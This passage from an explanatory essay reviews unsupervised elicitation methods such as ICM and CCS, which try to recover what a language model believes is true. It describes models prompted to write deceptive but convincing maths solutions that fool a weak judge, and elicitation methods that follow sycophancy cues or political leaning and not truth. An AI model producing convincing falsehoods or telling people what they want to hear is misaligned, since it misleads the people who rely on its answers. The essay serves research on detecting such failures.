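misconception: 0.6 × 0.95³ + 0.4 × 0.05³ = 0.514, or 1.0 bits

The other six labellings take more than 5 bits each. Selecting for coherence eliminates these inconsistent labellings but favours the misconception, because more people wrote it down. If the shares were reversed, it would favour the truth. ICM's score barely distinguishes the misconception from the truth, since in either labelling any two labels predict the third with about 95 percent confidence. The random labels ICM starts with could therefore determine which one it returns.

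Suppose we add a fourth claim, that it is winter in Australia when it is summer in Canada, and 95 percent of both groups call it true. This contradicts the misconception, because the two countries are always about equally far from the Sun. Most people who hold both beliefs have never noticed the contradiction, so it does not show up in the frequencies in their text. If the model works out the contradiction and rules out that combination, it can keep the whole misconception only by calling the Australian claim false. That set of answers has a penalty of 5.3 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for the true set. Consistency now favours the right answer, even though the model initially favoured the wrong one and received no outside information.

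ICM's rules would not catch this because they cover only obvious contradictions. In line with the example, Qiu and colleagues expect models that reason better to be harder to fool with coherent falsehoods, but they leave open whether coherence is enough to identify the truth.

### When the errors have a pattern

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. A model with no preference would put half of the probability on the correct solution and spread the rest over all the possible errors. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model put 59.0 percent on the correct solution, but smaller models did not favour the truth. When one false rule produced all the errors, the same model put 48.8 percent on the correct solution, and no model size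 favoured the truth. Training did slightly favour the truth over a false rule of a different design. The models were tiny by current standards, but as in the seasons example, training favoured the truth more over scattered mistakes than over systematic ones.

Errors can also lack a pattern where one might expect one. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for both honest solutions to difficult maths problems and wrong but convincing ones. A weak judge, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored solutions one at a time. But when it scored groups of about five solutions to related problems, the honest ones were more predictable from one another. Qiu and colleagues argue that fooling such a test across many related problems amounts to telling the truth. That seems too strong, since a liar who applied one false rule throughout might pass. They also note that they prompted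 the deception, and that naturally occurring deception may look different.

### Tests where something stands out more than truth

In a forum discussion of ICM, the method from *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, one contributor wrote that its value would depend on how it handles cases where an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests close to these cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They did not run ICM, but they included a method that feeds a model's predictions back to it, which needs less computation and had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

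When the prompt showed a character agreeing with a randomly chosen maths solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Odd punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these stand out less to the model. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and others were true, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

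The methods were also confident about questions with no factual answer. Given a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, they were about as sure of the value judgements as of the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, adds that the method of feeding predictions back ended up marking every politically liberal answer correct. Those labels are consistent with one another and nothing inside the loop would flag them, so the failure could go unnoticed in a real application without an answer key.

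None of these methods let the model reason before it judged, so the tests do not show whether working out the implications of a label, as in the Australian example, would have helped. The tests also used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than current models.

When only a few consistent accounts compete, a little outside information can be enough to identify the true one. One trusted label on any of the three claims about the seasons would make the true account the most coherent. CCS already relies on such information, because its probe sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true, and researchers have used correct labels to decide. But when Canavan and colleagues added labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, the methods improved only in some tests. The labels have to come from questions on which the true account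 and its rivals differ, and choosing those questions requires some idea of what the rivals are.
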